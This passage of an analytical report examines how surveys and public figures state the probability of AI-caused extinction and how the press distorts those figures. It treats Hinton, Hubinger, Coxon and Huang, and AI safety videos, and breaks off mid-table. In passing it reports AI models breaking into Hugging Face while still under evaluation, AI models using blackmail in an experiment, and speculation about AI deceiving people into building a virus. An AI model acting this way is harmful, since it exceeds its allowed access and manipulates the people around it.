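Grace's replies in the FAQ mostly address that extreme possibility. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach, sent reminders and paid people to take part. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit in annoyance at the questions about extinction. Even if the 5% who didn't finish had all been the least worried, the median would still have been 5%.

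Her strongest evidence comes from people with little interest in the subject. The 2023 survey asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Among those who said "very little" or "a little", the median risk they gave was still 5%, so safety campaigners can't be the reason for that figure. Only 10.3% of respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs.

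This reply makes the sample look fairer by showing that people who had barely considered the question gave the same answer as those who had. But it also means that some of the "experts" in the headlines were experts on machine learning who could hardly remember thinking about superhuman AI. Grace and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that the respondents are experts in AI research and not in forecasting it.

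Other biases may have the opposite effect. Grace found that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to take part but gave higher median risks, so including more of them would probably have raised the estimate. Women were also less likely to take part, and they expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in 2024, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

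Critics have also suggested that the organisers might shape the survey to please their funders. Grace answers that money for this work has been easy to find and that much of it goes to the respondents. She writes that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then feel obliged to introduce bias. This answers the charge of deliberate distortion fairly well. It is a weaker answer to the worry that people who already care about extinction will choose to ask about it, which leads to headlines about a 10% chance of extinction.

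A more basic complaint is that nobody has a sound technical basis for these numbers. Grace largely agrees, and says people should treat them as rough estimates and not act on the exact figures. But she argues that the surveys still disprove the earlier claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about it, which, if true, would have been a good reason for the public to relax. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether the median is 5% or 10%.

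### Which experts

Results differ much more when a survey draws on another group. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a summit they were due to attend. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%.

These AI safety leaders have probably thought about the question more than most AI researchers have. But many of them chose this career because they considered the risk high. "Experts put the risk of AI catastrophe at 25%" would be true of this group, but readers could not tell from the word "experts" that it excluded nearly everyone who builds AI and thinks the danger is small. Calling the group "AI safety leaders" would help readers judge roughly how much to discount the number.

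The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave even higher answers. Before the event, the median was in the 40% to 60% range and the mean was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap with AI researchers partly to self-selection, since people who attend such events are likely to be worried already. The organisers also added the word "unimpeded" in brackets to the question, which may have made people imagine AI development without restraint.

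| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | 10% | 18.3% |
| Safety and existential-risk leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at the Harvard event | Extinction or severe disempowerment, with "unimpeded" added | 40–60% | 50.5% |

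The safety leaders' question covered a shorter period than the researchers', which should have lowered their answers, so the different deadlines can't explain why the leaders' answers were higher. Timing may explain some of the difference, because AI advanced quickly between December 2024 and February 2026. But those 14 months seem unlikely to account for most of it, since the researchers' mean had risen by only two points in the previous 14.

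### Ten percent of a different catastrophe

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before they revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method to survey 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. Experts rated likelihood and severity only for the risks they specialised in.

The study's definition of catastrophe was far broader than extinction. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years without further safeguards, and explained that this meant more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses. A single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses, and an AI-driven crash that wiped that much off share prices but hurt nobody might also qualify.

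NDTV placed the Delphi study's 10% figure just after Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and introduced it by saying that not all estimates were so alarming. That remark makes sense only if readers notice that the two percentages refer to different events, and to its credit, NDTV printed the definition that lets them do so. If a headline shortened both to "a 10% chance of AI catastrophe", the Delphi study would seem to confirm Hinton's estimate.

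The study also warned against combining its figures. To see why, suppose that each of 24 risks had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9²⁴, or about 92%, if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they were 24 descriptions of the same disaster. The figure would depend on how the risks overlap, which separate ratings from separate groups of specialists don't measure.

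The experts also didn't agree on what to worry about. When each chose three top concerns from the full list, only 26.8% picked the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks. The headline "Experts name cyberattacks and weapons as their top AI concern" would be accurate, although nearly three-quarters of the experts left that concern out of their top three.

### A forecast about other forecasters

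The organisation that runs a survey can also lose the meaning of its own question. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks experts for predictions about AI. One question described several scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from slow to rapid progress. These were too broad to check precisely, so the institute asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would eventually judge each one the closest match to what had happened.

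The institute's report presented the average prediction for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance that rapid progress would happen. The institute corrected the report and its forum post, *Introducing LEAP*, after criticism in which a forum writer called titotal seems to have played an important part. The new wording was that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

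Two experts can give that same answer and expect quite different things. One may see a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that every panellist calls it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. The other may be certain that progress will be middling and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway, which leaves no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid".

The technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated the plain version in a blog post that December, as "only a 23% chance". The word "only" made the figure sound reassuring about the pace of AI, which the original answers could not justify. Wladawsky-Berger can hardly be blamed for trusting the institute's own summary, but a correction to the report does not change the posts that quoted it.

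### The same question, put to language models

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question, word for word. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. Someone who asks a second chatbot to check the first will therefore probably get about 10% again. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, so Kauk thinks it unlikely that the figure is an independent judgement. It may partly echo the published polls. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus about AI risk that does not exist among humans.

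## September 2026: a resignation, a 10% estimate and the Newsnight clip

The estimate behind much of the news in September 2026 came from a few sentences on social media rather than a survey. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September with a warning about extinction. Within about a day, Evan Hubinger, who led the company's work on alignment science, had added an estimate of 10%, and a BBC presenter had asked Geoffrey Hinton about it on television. Coxon, Hubinger and Hinton made different claims, but later reports often merged them.

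### Two posts, 83 minutes apart

Coxon, then 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. In a thread on X he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), published two days after he resigned, shows that post with 24.1 million views.

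Coxon was describing what other people believed, and he gave an outcome and a date but no probability. NDTV Profit (2026) reported the belief as Coxon's own. He presumably shares it, but the news was that his colleagues did. On CNN the next evening, he explained that he was afraid of AI that makes itself more intelligent, not of today's models. A reader who saw only the post about the end of the decade could easily have missed this.

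Hubinger replied 83 minutes after that post. He wrote that Coxon was correct, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He also admitted that Anthropic, though trying hard, still had no plan for aligning superintelligence. His decade runs to about 2036, while Coxon's ends with 2030. His estimate also has no upper limit, so 11% and 60% would both fit.

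By the time Zeteo published, Hubinger's post had 40.2 million views, two-thirds more than Coxon's. It had fewer than half as many likes but more than three times as many replies, perhaps partly because a number gives people something to argue with. In his Financial Times column *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) suggests two other reasons: the timing, soon after AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face, and the post's "maniacally cheery exclamation mark". In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) also criticized the tone, saying Hubinger had announced possible extinction like a "fun little factoid". Wennerberg also criticized a long post by another safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, for burying its warning under dry qualifications, and gave protesters credit for posters that read "AI WILL KILL US ALL", though these are clear only because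 they leave out the probability.

Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote in answer to Hubinger that he didn't know his probabilities for literal extinction, but that at the current pace humanity would be "quite lucky" to stay on the narrow path between the bad outcomes. Taken literally, that is gloomier than Hubinger's post, since "quite lucky" suggests that things will probably go badly, though Wolfe was talking about a wider range of disasters. His post had 506,000 views, about one-eightieth as many as Hubinger's. Zeteo counted him among nine experts warning that AI could kill everyone "very soon", although he had not written that.

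An Irish Times column combined the two best-known posts into a forecast that neither man had made. *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asks why anyone should pay into a pension if there is a more than 10% chance that everyone will be dead by the next football World Cup. It credits the forecast to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic. Coxon was the "whistleblower" and the 2030 deadline was his, but the percentage was Hubinger's and covered ten years. The Los Angeles Times made much the same mistake in its key points.

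The difference is easy to calculate if the risk is the same every year. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years leaves a 90% chance of survival, so the chance of extinction in the first four years is

1 − 0.9^(4/10) ≈ 0.04, or 4%.

Hubinger may not think the risk is spread evenly, and his figure was a minimum, so 4% isn't his estimate for 2030. But the column more than doubled the figure a reader could reasonably infer from his post. The difference matters little for the pension, because even someone with a 10% chance of dying before retirement has a 90% chance of needing the money.

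### The interview, turn by turn

Victoria Derbyshire interviewed Hinton for the BBC programme Newsnight on 9 September. She asked whether he thought the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade was "greater than 10%". The number and the time frame were Hubinger's, so she was asking Hinton to judge another person's estimate before he had offered his own.

He began by saying that "we've never created beings that may soon be smarter than us" and that nobody knew what would happen. According to NDTV, he thought it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%. He then said that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" to him, but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

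This was a good answer for television. Together with the question, it gave an outcome, a time horizon, a probability and an honest account of the basis for the estimate, and lacked only a condition. The double negative also mattered, because calling 10% "not unreasonable" means that a sensible person might give that figure, but leaves room for others, perhaps 5% or 25%.

Derbyshire replied, "But you just said 10% doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", and specified that she meant the chance of AI killing all humans. She quoted him accurately but left out the decade and his caveat. By saying "but", she also treated the caveat as a retreat from the number, when Hinton had offered both together. He answered, "Yes", confirming what he had said a moment earlier, although a viewer could easily hear it as "yes, the chance is 10%". Derbyshire said, "Wow... oh my God."

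She then asked how AI could kill everyone. Hinton answered that something much smarter than people would have so many ways of doing it that he didn't think it was worth speculating, according to the transcript in The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026). When she pressed him for one example, he said AI could cause "complete chaos just by talking to people" and also mentioned biological viruses, computer viruses and cyberattacks. He said AI could get rid of people "if it wanted to", so people had to work out how to design it "so that it won't want to", which was the only part of the exchange about what anyone should do.

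### What Newsnight posted, and what others made of it

Newsnight posted a clip the same day. In the caption, it quoted Derbyshire's restatement, the "Yes" and the "Wow… oh my God", then explained that she and Hinton had been discussing an Anthropic researcher's prediction. The quoted lines included the outcome and the probability but left out the ten-year timeframe and Hinton's view that nobody could give a sensible estimate.

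The video was probably fairer than the caption. One viewer quoted by The Poke told people to go to the 41-second mark for the presenter's reaction. About 100 words can be spoken in 41 seconds, which is enough for the original question and Hinton's whole answer. If the clip included both, people who played it from the beginning heard the caveat, which those who only read the caption or skipped to the reaction missed. The Poke's transcript starts at the restatement.

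Several viewers in The Poke's article reacted more to Derbyshire than to Hinton. One wrote that it was "getting real when the anchors are breaking character", and another that her reaction gave them chills. Her response was a striking change from March 2023, when White House reporters laughed at a question about everyone dying. But it wasn't evidence about the size of the risk. She had read out the same percentage in her question, and presumably learned only that a Nobel laureate accepted it.

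Written reports of Hinton's answer varied widely. Harford quoted both halves of it, and NDTV Profit included his remark that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Zeteo reported that he had called 10% a reasonable estimate, dropping the double negative and the caveat. NDTV quoted him in full but began its article by saying that he had called a prediction of "more than a 10% chance" not unreasonable. The Chinese site DoNews went further in a column titled *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* ("Hinton hits back at Jensen Huang"), reporting that Hinton himself had put the risk of extinction within ten years at "above 10%".

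The word "above" came from Derbyshire's question. It probably didn't misrepresent Hinton's opinion by much, since he usually gives a range of 10–20%. It was more misleading that DoNews kept his remark that 1% would be foolish but left out his admission that nobody could give a sensible estimate, because this made him seem more certain than he was.

### Did Hinton's estimate rise?

Hinton gave a 10–20% estimate in late 2024, but DoNews presented his figures as a steady rise from 10% in 2023 to 10–20% in October 2026. In the 2024 interview, on the BBC's *Today* programme, he was asked whether he had changed his mind about a one-in-ten chance of an AI apocalypse. He said he hadn't really, and gave 10–20%. When Sajid Javid, a former British finance minister, remarked that he was going up, Hinton agreed that any change was upwards. Root.cz's *Geoffrey Hinton říká, že s pravděpodobností 10-20 %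 lidstvo vymře* reported both figures as the chance of extinction within 30 years.

Hinton has never claimed much precision for these numbers. In August 2026 he told CNN that estimates like his amounted to a "wild guess" (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*, Axios). In a later interview with NDTV he called 10–20% more of a "gut feeling" than a scientific estimate (NDTV Profit). He doesn't always give a number. On Channel 4 News in November he spoke of a "significant chance" that superintelligent AI would turn against humanity (*Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, 24 Chasa).

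Other interviews referred to different outcomes. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), a summary of a public conversation in July 2025, gives a 20% chance of catastrophic harm. In the December 2025 CNN interview covered in Mint's *'Godfather of AI' warns software engineering jobs could shrink sharply in 2026*, the danger was that AI would take over the world.

| When and where | Figure or wording | Outcome | Time horizon | Reported by |
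|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 10% | Catastrophic consequences for humanity | None | DoNews |
| Late 2024, BBC radio | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years | Root.cz |
| July 2025, public conversation | 20% | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years | Digital Watch |
| December 2025, CNN | 10–20% | AI takes over the world | None | Mint |
| August 2026, CNN | 10–20%, a "wild guess" | Societal collapse | None | Scribner |
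| 9 September 2026, Newsnight | 10%, "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Ten years, from the question | NDTV |
| Autumn 2026, NDTV | 10–20%, a "gut feeling" | Catastrophic harm | None | NDTV Profit |
| October 2026, The Guardian | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | "Coming decades" | Constantin |
| November 2026, Channel 4 News | "Significant chance" | AI turns against humanity | None | 24 Chasa |

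The event and the deadline in Hinton's estimate have changed far more than the number. Reporters introduced some of this variety. "Societal collapse", for instance, is Scribner's description of what an interviewer later asked Jensen Huang about. But the outcomes are different enough that Hinton should give them different probabilities, unless he thinks that one of them nearly always leads to the others.

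His estimates cover different periods, so it is hard to tell whether he became more worried. If the risk is the same every year, 10–20% over 30 years is about 3.5–7% over ten. The 10% over ten years that he accepted on Newsnight would then be an increase, even though 10% is the bottom of the older range. But the July 2025 figure, 20% over 20 years, is about 10.6% over ten, almost the same as the Newsnight figure. Someone could therefore argue for either a rise or no change by choosing which earlier estimate to use.

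Hinton's descriptions of how worried he is are more informative than his 10–20% estimate. In April 2025 he told CBS that AI had developed even faster than he had expected (Nolan, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). That December he told CNN that he was "probably more worried" because it had progressed faster than he thought, but he repeated the same estimate in that interview. This suggests the estimate is a gut feeling about how to describe a serious danger, since a measurement would have changed after such news.

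### Jensen Huang's zero

Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, became the best-known critic of such estimates. In a CBS interview that aired on 20 September, he said there was a "0% chance" that AI would destroy the world by 2030. He suspected that people who predicted this had ulterior motives, perhaps political ones or a wish for attention.

Huang gave his 0% estimate in reply to Coxon's deadline, but Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world* presented it as a reply to Hubinger, whose estimate covered about six more years. The two numbers don't strictly conflict, because someone who expects dangerous systems to arrive in the early 2030s could put the risk near zero by 2030 and above 10% by 2036. Tom's Hardware noticed the gap and printed "What about by 2031?" under its headline.

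Other reports dropped the year. The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there's '0% chance' that world will end* (2026), a Bloomberg story, included 2030 in its full headline but opened by reporting that Huang had said AI posed no extinction risk to humanity. Hindustan Times' *'0 per cent chance'* also left out the date when it gave the figure, just above the quotation that included it. This turned a confident claim about four years into a claim about all time. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026) was safer because it reported his attitude and left out the number.

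An earlier headline had made Huang sound far less certain than he was. In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang admits he doesn't know if AI will eventually destroy humanity*, Kundu reports that the podcaster Joe Rogan asked Huang about Elon Musk's estimate of a 20% chance that AI could destroy humanity. Huang didn't answer directly but made clear that he didn't believe the apocalyptic stories. He had also said that nobody really knows how AI will affect people's lives, but that was in a discussion of the race with China. The headline turned these two remarks into an admission about extinction. Readers who saw only the headlines would have thought he had gone from not knowing to being completely certain, when he had been a sceptic all along.

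On 23 September, Huang said on Ezra Klein's podcast for The New York Times that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist didn't make it scientific. He was right about that, and as Scribner pointed out, Hinton had conceded it in August when he called the figure a "wild guess". Huang concluded "Enough predictions", while Hinton thinks a danger nobody can calculate still calls for a warning.

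Huang also cited Hinton's record against him, saying that he loved Hinton but hated his predictions, all of which had been wrong. Dong's (董) Chinese account of the interview, *黄仁勋：AI"末日论"太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, gives the example of radiologists, whose jobs Hinton had expected AI to eliminate. Huang said that AI had increased the demand for them. Hinton replied in The Guardian that people had recently dismissed the idea of rogue AI agents communicating with one another as science fiction, and added, "And it's all happened." It is fair to distrust Hinton's dates because of the radiologists and still listen to him about what AI might do because of the agents. We can't tell from either case whether the chance of extinction is nearer 10% or 0.1%.

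His remaining complaint was that doom predictions are "hurtful". He worried that they would scare young people away from college by making them think AI would leave them without jobs. That may be a real harm, but it comes from predictions about employment, and it wouldn't make extinction less likely.

### Does a precise zero meet the same objection?

Geo News (2026) reports that Hinton replied on CNN that if 10% is unscientific because no research supports it, 0% has the same problem. He argued that Huang's confidence was misplaced because nobody can calculate the risk from a technology that has never existed before.

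Zero is harder to defend than 10%. Under the ordinary rules of probability, a person revises an estimate by multiplying it by a factor that depends on the new evidence, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Even seeing AI systems seize power stations could not raise an estimate of 0%. Forecasting contests that use logarithmic scoring also penalize zero heavily. A forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened, so a forecaster who gave the event a 10% chance scores −2.3, and one who gave it 1% scores −4.6. A forecaster who gave it 0% scores minus infinity, which no number of later successes can offset.

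Huang was speaking casually, and most people use "0%" to mean "too small to worry about". He also argued to Klein that AI is software without a will of its own, that engineers can isolate it, and that a company that has lost control of a product shouldn't release it. But models can do damage before release. The OpenAI models that reached the internet in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems were still under evaluation. Huang's arguments could support a low estimate for 2030, but not an estimate of zero.

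Each man also pointed to the other side's motives. Hinton told NDTV that people like Huang had a large financial interest in not slowing AI down, since Huang wants to sell more chips. That interest is a good reason to check Huang's arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that they're wrong.

### Should experts give a number at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a more thorough case against these numbers in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They reposted it in 2026, adding "(still)" to the title, because p(doom) was now driving public debate. They object to governments using estimates of extinction risk to justify restrictions. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP panel of AI experts.

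They describe three ways to support a probability. An insurer uses records of similar drivers, but nothing similar to human extinction by AI has ever happened. An astronomer can combine thousands of observed small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often a huge one will occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI companies and governments will behave. The remaining way is personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, with a median of 3%. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, had a median of 0.38%. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other, and few people changed their minds.

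A good forecasting record doesn't settle whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. That forecaster would give 1% to a one-in-a-million event, overestimating its probability by a factor of ten thousand. Under logarithmic scoring, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart confidently, because they differ only on very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor add that someone with a range of estimates in mind has a reason to report the high end, since the scoring heavily penalizes a figure near zero if the event happens. This worry seems less serious in practice, because the superforecasters, who are the most used to being scored, gave the lowest numbers.

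Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters have no special knowledge that would make their hunches about AI extinction more credible than anyone else's. This seems right about the percentage, but it seems to understate what forecasters know. Hubinger can't know that the risk is above 10%, but he was in a good position to know whether Anthropic had a plan for aligning superintelligence. His statement that it had no such plan was the most useful part of his post, because other researchers can examine it, the company can dispute it, and a government could ask for the plan. Yet the Irish Times column and many other reports used only the percentage.

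A commenter on the 2024 essay argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is odd for Narayanan and Kapoor to be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to make things worse. Their answer is that anyone who wants to limit other people's freedom has to justify doing so. That is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but it only determines who must provide the evidence and doesn't help estimate the risk. Another commenter raised a problem for both sides, which is that AI risk has no baseline. Scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid hitting Earth if nobody does anything about it, but any AI company will do some safety work, as Christiano also pointed out. A percentage for AI therefore assumes some amount of safety work, and neither Hubinger nor Hinton specified how much.

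Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said in a CNN report carried by Scripps News that scientific claims need to be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". A 10% chance of extinction by 2036 is hard to falsify. If everyone is still alive then, Hubinger can say he thought survival was the most likely outcome. Survival is certain if the risk is zero and has a 90% chance if the risk is 10%, so living through the decade would favour zero over 10% by only ten to nine. An uneventful 2030 would also do little to test Huang's zero, and if extinction did happen, nobody would be left to record the result of either forecast.

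The explanations behind the number are easier to test. Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, asked for a chain of physical evidence before anyone legislates. He pointed out that designs for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but control of the supply chains stops most people from making them. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggested that a smarter AI could get around such controls by tricking a person into building and releasing a virus. Researchers could test how well AI deceives people, or how much it helps someone in a laboratory. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks such details don't matter, because a superintelligence would find methods that people can't imagine. Hinton's first answer to Derbyshire was similar. A beginner can expect to lose to a chess champion without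 knowing which moves will do it because the beginner has seen the champion's results, whereas nobody has seen any results from a superintelligence.

Asking about smaller disasters is another way to make forecasts testable. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses, which may help them judge the forecasts of larger ones. The AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Extinction would have to be less likely still, so their estimates are much lower than Hinton's. Harford doubts that swapping p(doom) figures is a good way to start a serious conversation about regulation, and suspects it may be a way to avoid one.

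Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told the Irish Times that the forecasts do harm, because frightened people may become paralysed or hand over power in return for a promise of safety. She has written that predictions about AI are "all over the place because we are clueless", but also that the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is probably closer to the truth. It is hard to see how she can know that if everyone is clueless. Hinton has a similar difficulty, because he says that nobody can give a sensible estimate but also that 1% would be a very foolish one. Both seem to think that people can rule out some numbers without being able to pick the right one. That is a sensible position, but they would have to explain their grounds for ruling those numbers out.

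Hinton answered his critics in The Guardian in October. He said he wasn't predicting anything specific and that "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*). If people heard that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he said, they wouldn't get on it.

Hinton's bus comparison would still work if his 10% estimate were ten times too high, because hardly anyone would board a bus with a 1% chance of crashing, but not if it were a million times too high, because people board buses with tiny risks every day. So the estimate has to be at least roughly right as a probability, and can't just be a way of sounding serious. Hinton argues that the danger is serious because less intelligent beings almost never control more intelligent ones. In 2024 the only exception he could think of was a baby controlling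 its mother. This is a reason to worry, but it doesn't show whether the probability is 10% or 1%.

A percentage may not even convey how serious the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Derbyshire, by contrast, said "oh my God" on hearing a lower figure, 10%.

In another CNN interview, Hinton described the risk without a number. He said that if people didn't work out how to make AI safe, there was "a real possibility it could destroy us". Afifi-Sabet used the sentence as a headline in *Quote of the day by legendary computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton*. It includes the condition that was missing on Newsnight and doesn't claim to be precise, but a "real possibility" could mean 1% or 50%, so a listener can't tell from it how worried Hinton is. Geo News kept the number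 and addressed Huang's complaint by explaining in one sentence that the 10% was Hinton's assessment of an uncertain risk, and that no scientific testing had established it.

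## Short videos made to warn the public

Many short videos about AI risk come from people who want to warn the public, rather than from a newsroom like the Newsnight clip. They have more reason than a news editor to keep a speaker's conditions, because a condition such as "unless governments act" is often the point of the message. They also have to stop strangers from scrolling past, and they can see from daily view counts which videos succeed.

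### Michaël Trazzi's daily clips

In August 2025 Michaël Trazzi, who had directed a documentary about a California AI safety bill, asked donors on the funding site Manifund to pay for 20 weeks of daily clips on TikTok and YouTube. He wanted $2,000 a week, about what he thought he would earn as a machine-learning engineer in France. He argued that most videos about AI safety were long and on YouTube, so they missed younger people who get their information from TikTok. He aimed for 6.5 to 10 million views by the end of the year and at least 15,000 followers, and hoped a few of those followers would eventually work on AI safety.

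Trazzi took his clips from interviews other people had done with Geoffrey Hinton, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Sam Altman and others. He spent five or six hours a day searching podcasts for the best moments and another two or three reframing them for phone screens, fixing the sound and trying out captions. He cut three to five clips and posted only the best, because he thought TikTok favoured accounts that posted one to three times a day. He also tried to post soon after an interview came out, when the algorithm was more likely to promote the clip.

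Trazzi mixed videos about safety with others that only showed AI was important, because he expected those to bring viewers to the safety videos. Among the examples he gave donors, a clip of Daniel Kokotajlo on how quickly AI might start improving itself had 55,000 views, and one of Tristan Harris on an experiment in which AI models used blackmail had 176,000. A clip of Altman explaining that ChatGPT conversations might not stay private in a lawsuit had 600,000.

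In the first four weeks of the grant, Trazzi reported five million views, half of his best-case target for the whole 20 weeks. That works out to a cost of $1.60 per thousand views, compared with his figure of $5 to $15 for TikTok advertising. Nearly a quarter of the views came from one clip, in which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, described what AI would do in the next year or two.

The proposal counted 1.3 million views in the month before the grant as "more than 1M people", but someone who watched five clips would account for five views. The audience was also older than Trazzi had hoped. He later reported that 88% of his TikTok viewers were over 25 and 61% were over 35.

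Donors mostly questioned the price. Marcus Abramovitch doubted that reposting short clips was a full-time job worth $100,000 a year, and thought that students or people in poorer countries could achieve four or five times as much for the same money. Trazzi replied that few people understood both AI and short-form editing, and that a new account might go months without finding an audience. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI, agreed with Trazzi that the work was highly skilled.

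Other commenters asked what the views would achieve. Nathan Metzger pointed out that some of the most popular clips barely touched on safety and that none told viewers what to do next. Trazzi said that an appeal at the end makes people leave instead of watching again, so TikTok shows the video to fewer people. He was counting on repeated exposure, since most people who work on AI safety came across the subject several times first. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wasn't confident that the project was a good idea but donated enough to fund it for another month, partly to find out whether it was.

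Austin Chen, who had also contributed, asked how much anyone can shape a message by selecting from what others have said. Trazzi conceded that profoundly changing the public story would take original videos. He described his job as finding the important message in an interview that would resonate most with a particular audience. A headline writer does much the same, and both can distort a speaker's view without misquoting a word. One of the clips Trazzi listed in September was called "When Machines do all the work civilization ends". The word "when" implies that machines will do all the work, while "if" would have left that open.

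### Asking an expert first

A creator can reduce such errors by asking someone who knows the subject to check the script before releasing the video. Caitlin, who had a six-month grant to move into AI policy, tried this informally while starting @AICuriousGirl, a TikTok and Instagram channel with videos of one to two minutes. Her friends and roommates had been reviewing the videos, and she asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, many of whom work on AI risk, to review them too, beginning with drafts of the first two episodes.

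She could post videos without anyone approving the scripts. She planned to publish as much as possible to learn what worked, which can't have left much time for checking, and she warned that the videos would be unpolished. She asked for help replacing "skeptical optimism", her phrase for the channel's tone, and one reader suggested 15 alternatives.

*PaperTok* (Cristobal, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses AI to turn a research paper into a script and then a short video, and builds in steps for the researcher to correct both. The team tested it with 18 researchers and showed videos to 100 people recruited online. Participants found PaperTok's videos more engaging than those from two existing tools and about as informative. This suggests that a video can be made livelier without losing information, but the comparison measured people's impressions, not how well they understood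 the research.

A script about AI might include the line, "Experts think there's a 50% chance that AI kills us all." A reviewer can ask which experts, by when and on what assumptions, and the creator can quickly fix the sentence. The reviewer can't confirm that 50% is right, because experts disagree so widely. Reviewers who share the creator's fears may also miss that a script leaves out the sceptics, so it would help to have at least one person who disagrees review it.

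Expert review helps less with clips like Trazzi's, because an expert can check that the cut is faithful to the interview but can't rewrite what Hinton or Altman said. If the cut is misleading, the editor can only start the clip a sentence earlier, add a caption or choose another clip. Anyone can also cut the video again after it is published.

### What a minute of attention costs

In September 2025 Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to measure which AI safety videos were worth paying for. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that estimates how much good a donation does, and they wanted a similar measure for efforts to make AI safe. Their unit was the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

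Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa measures the quality of the audience, where a random person scores 1 and a more influential viewer scores higher. Qf measures the fidelity of the message, or how well an important idea gets across compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a long-established explainer of AI safety on YouTube. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the rater wants viewers to hear. Dividing the total by the cost of the videos, including unpaid work, gives a figure per dollar.

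Abramovitch and Chen concluded that good channels produced about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. They also found that videos of 5 to 30 minutes did better than long podcasts or short clips. For comparison, paying people the average global income to watch would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar.

The figures for Miles and Trazzi show how much the result depends on the quality ratings. The Miles figures are Abramovitch's estimates, and the minutes for Trazzi are the corrected ones he supplied after publication.

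| | Miles's YouTube videos | Trazzi's TikTok clips |
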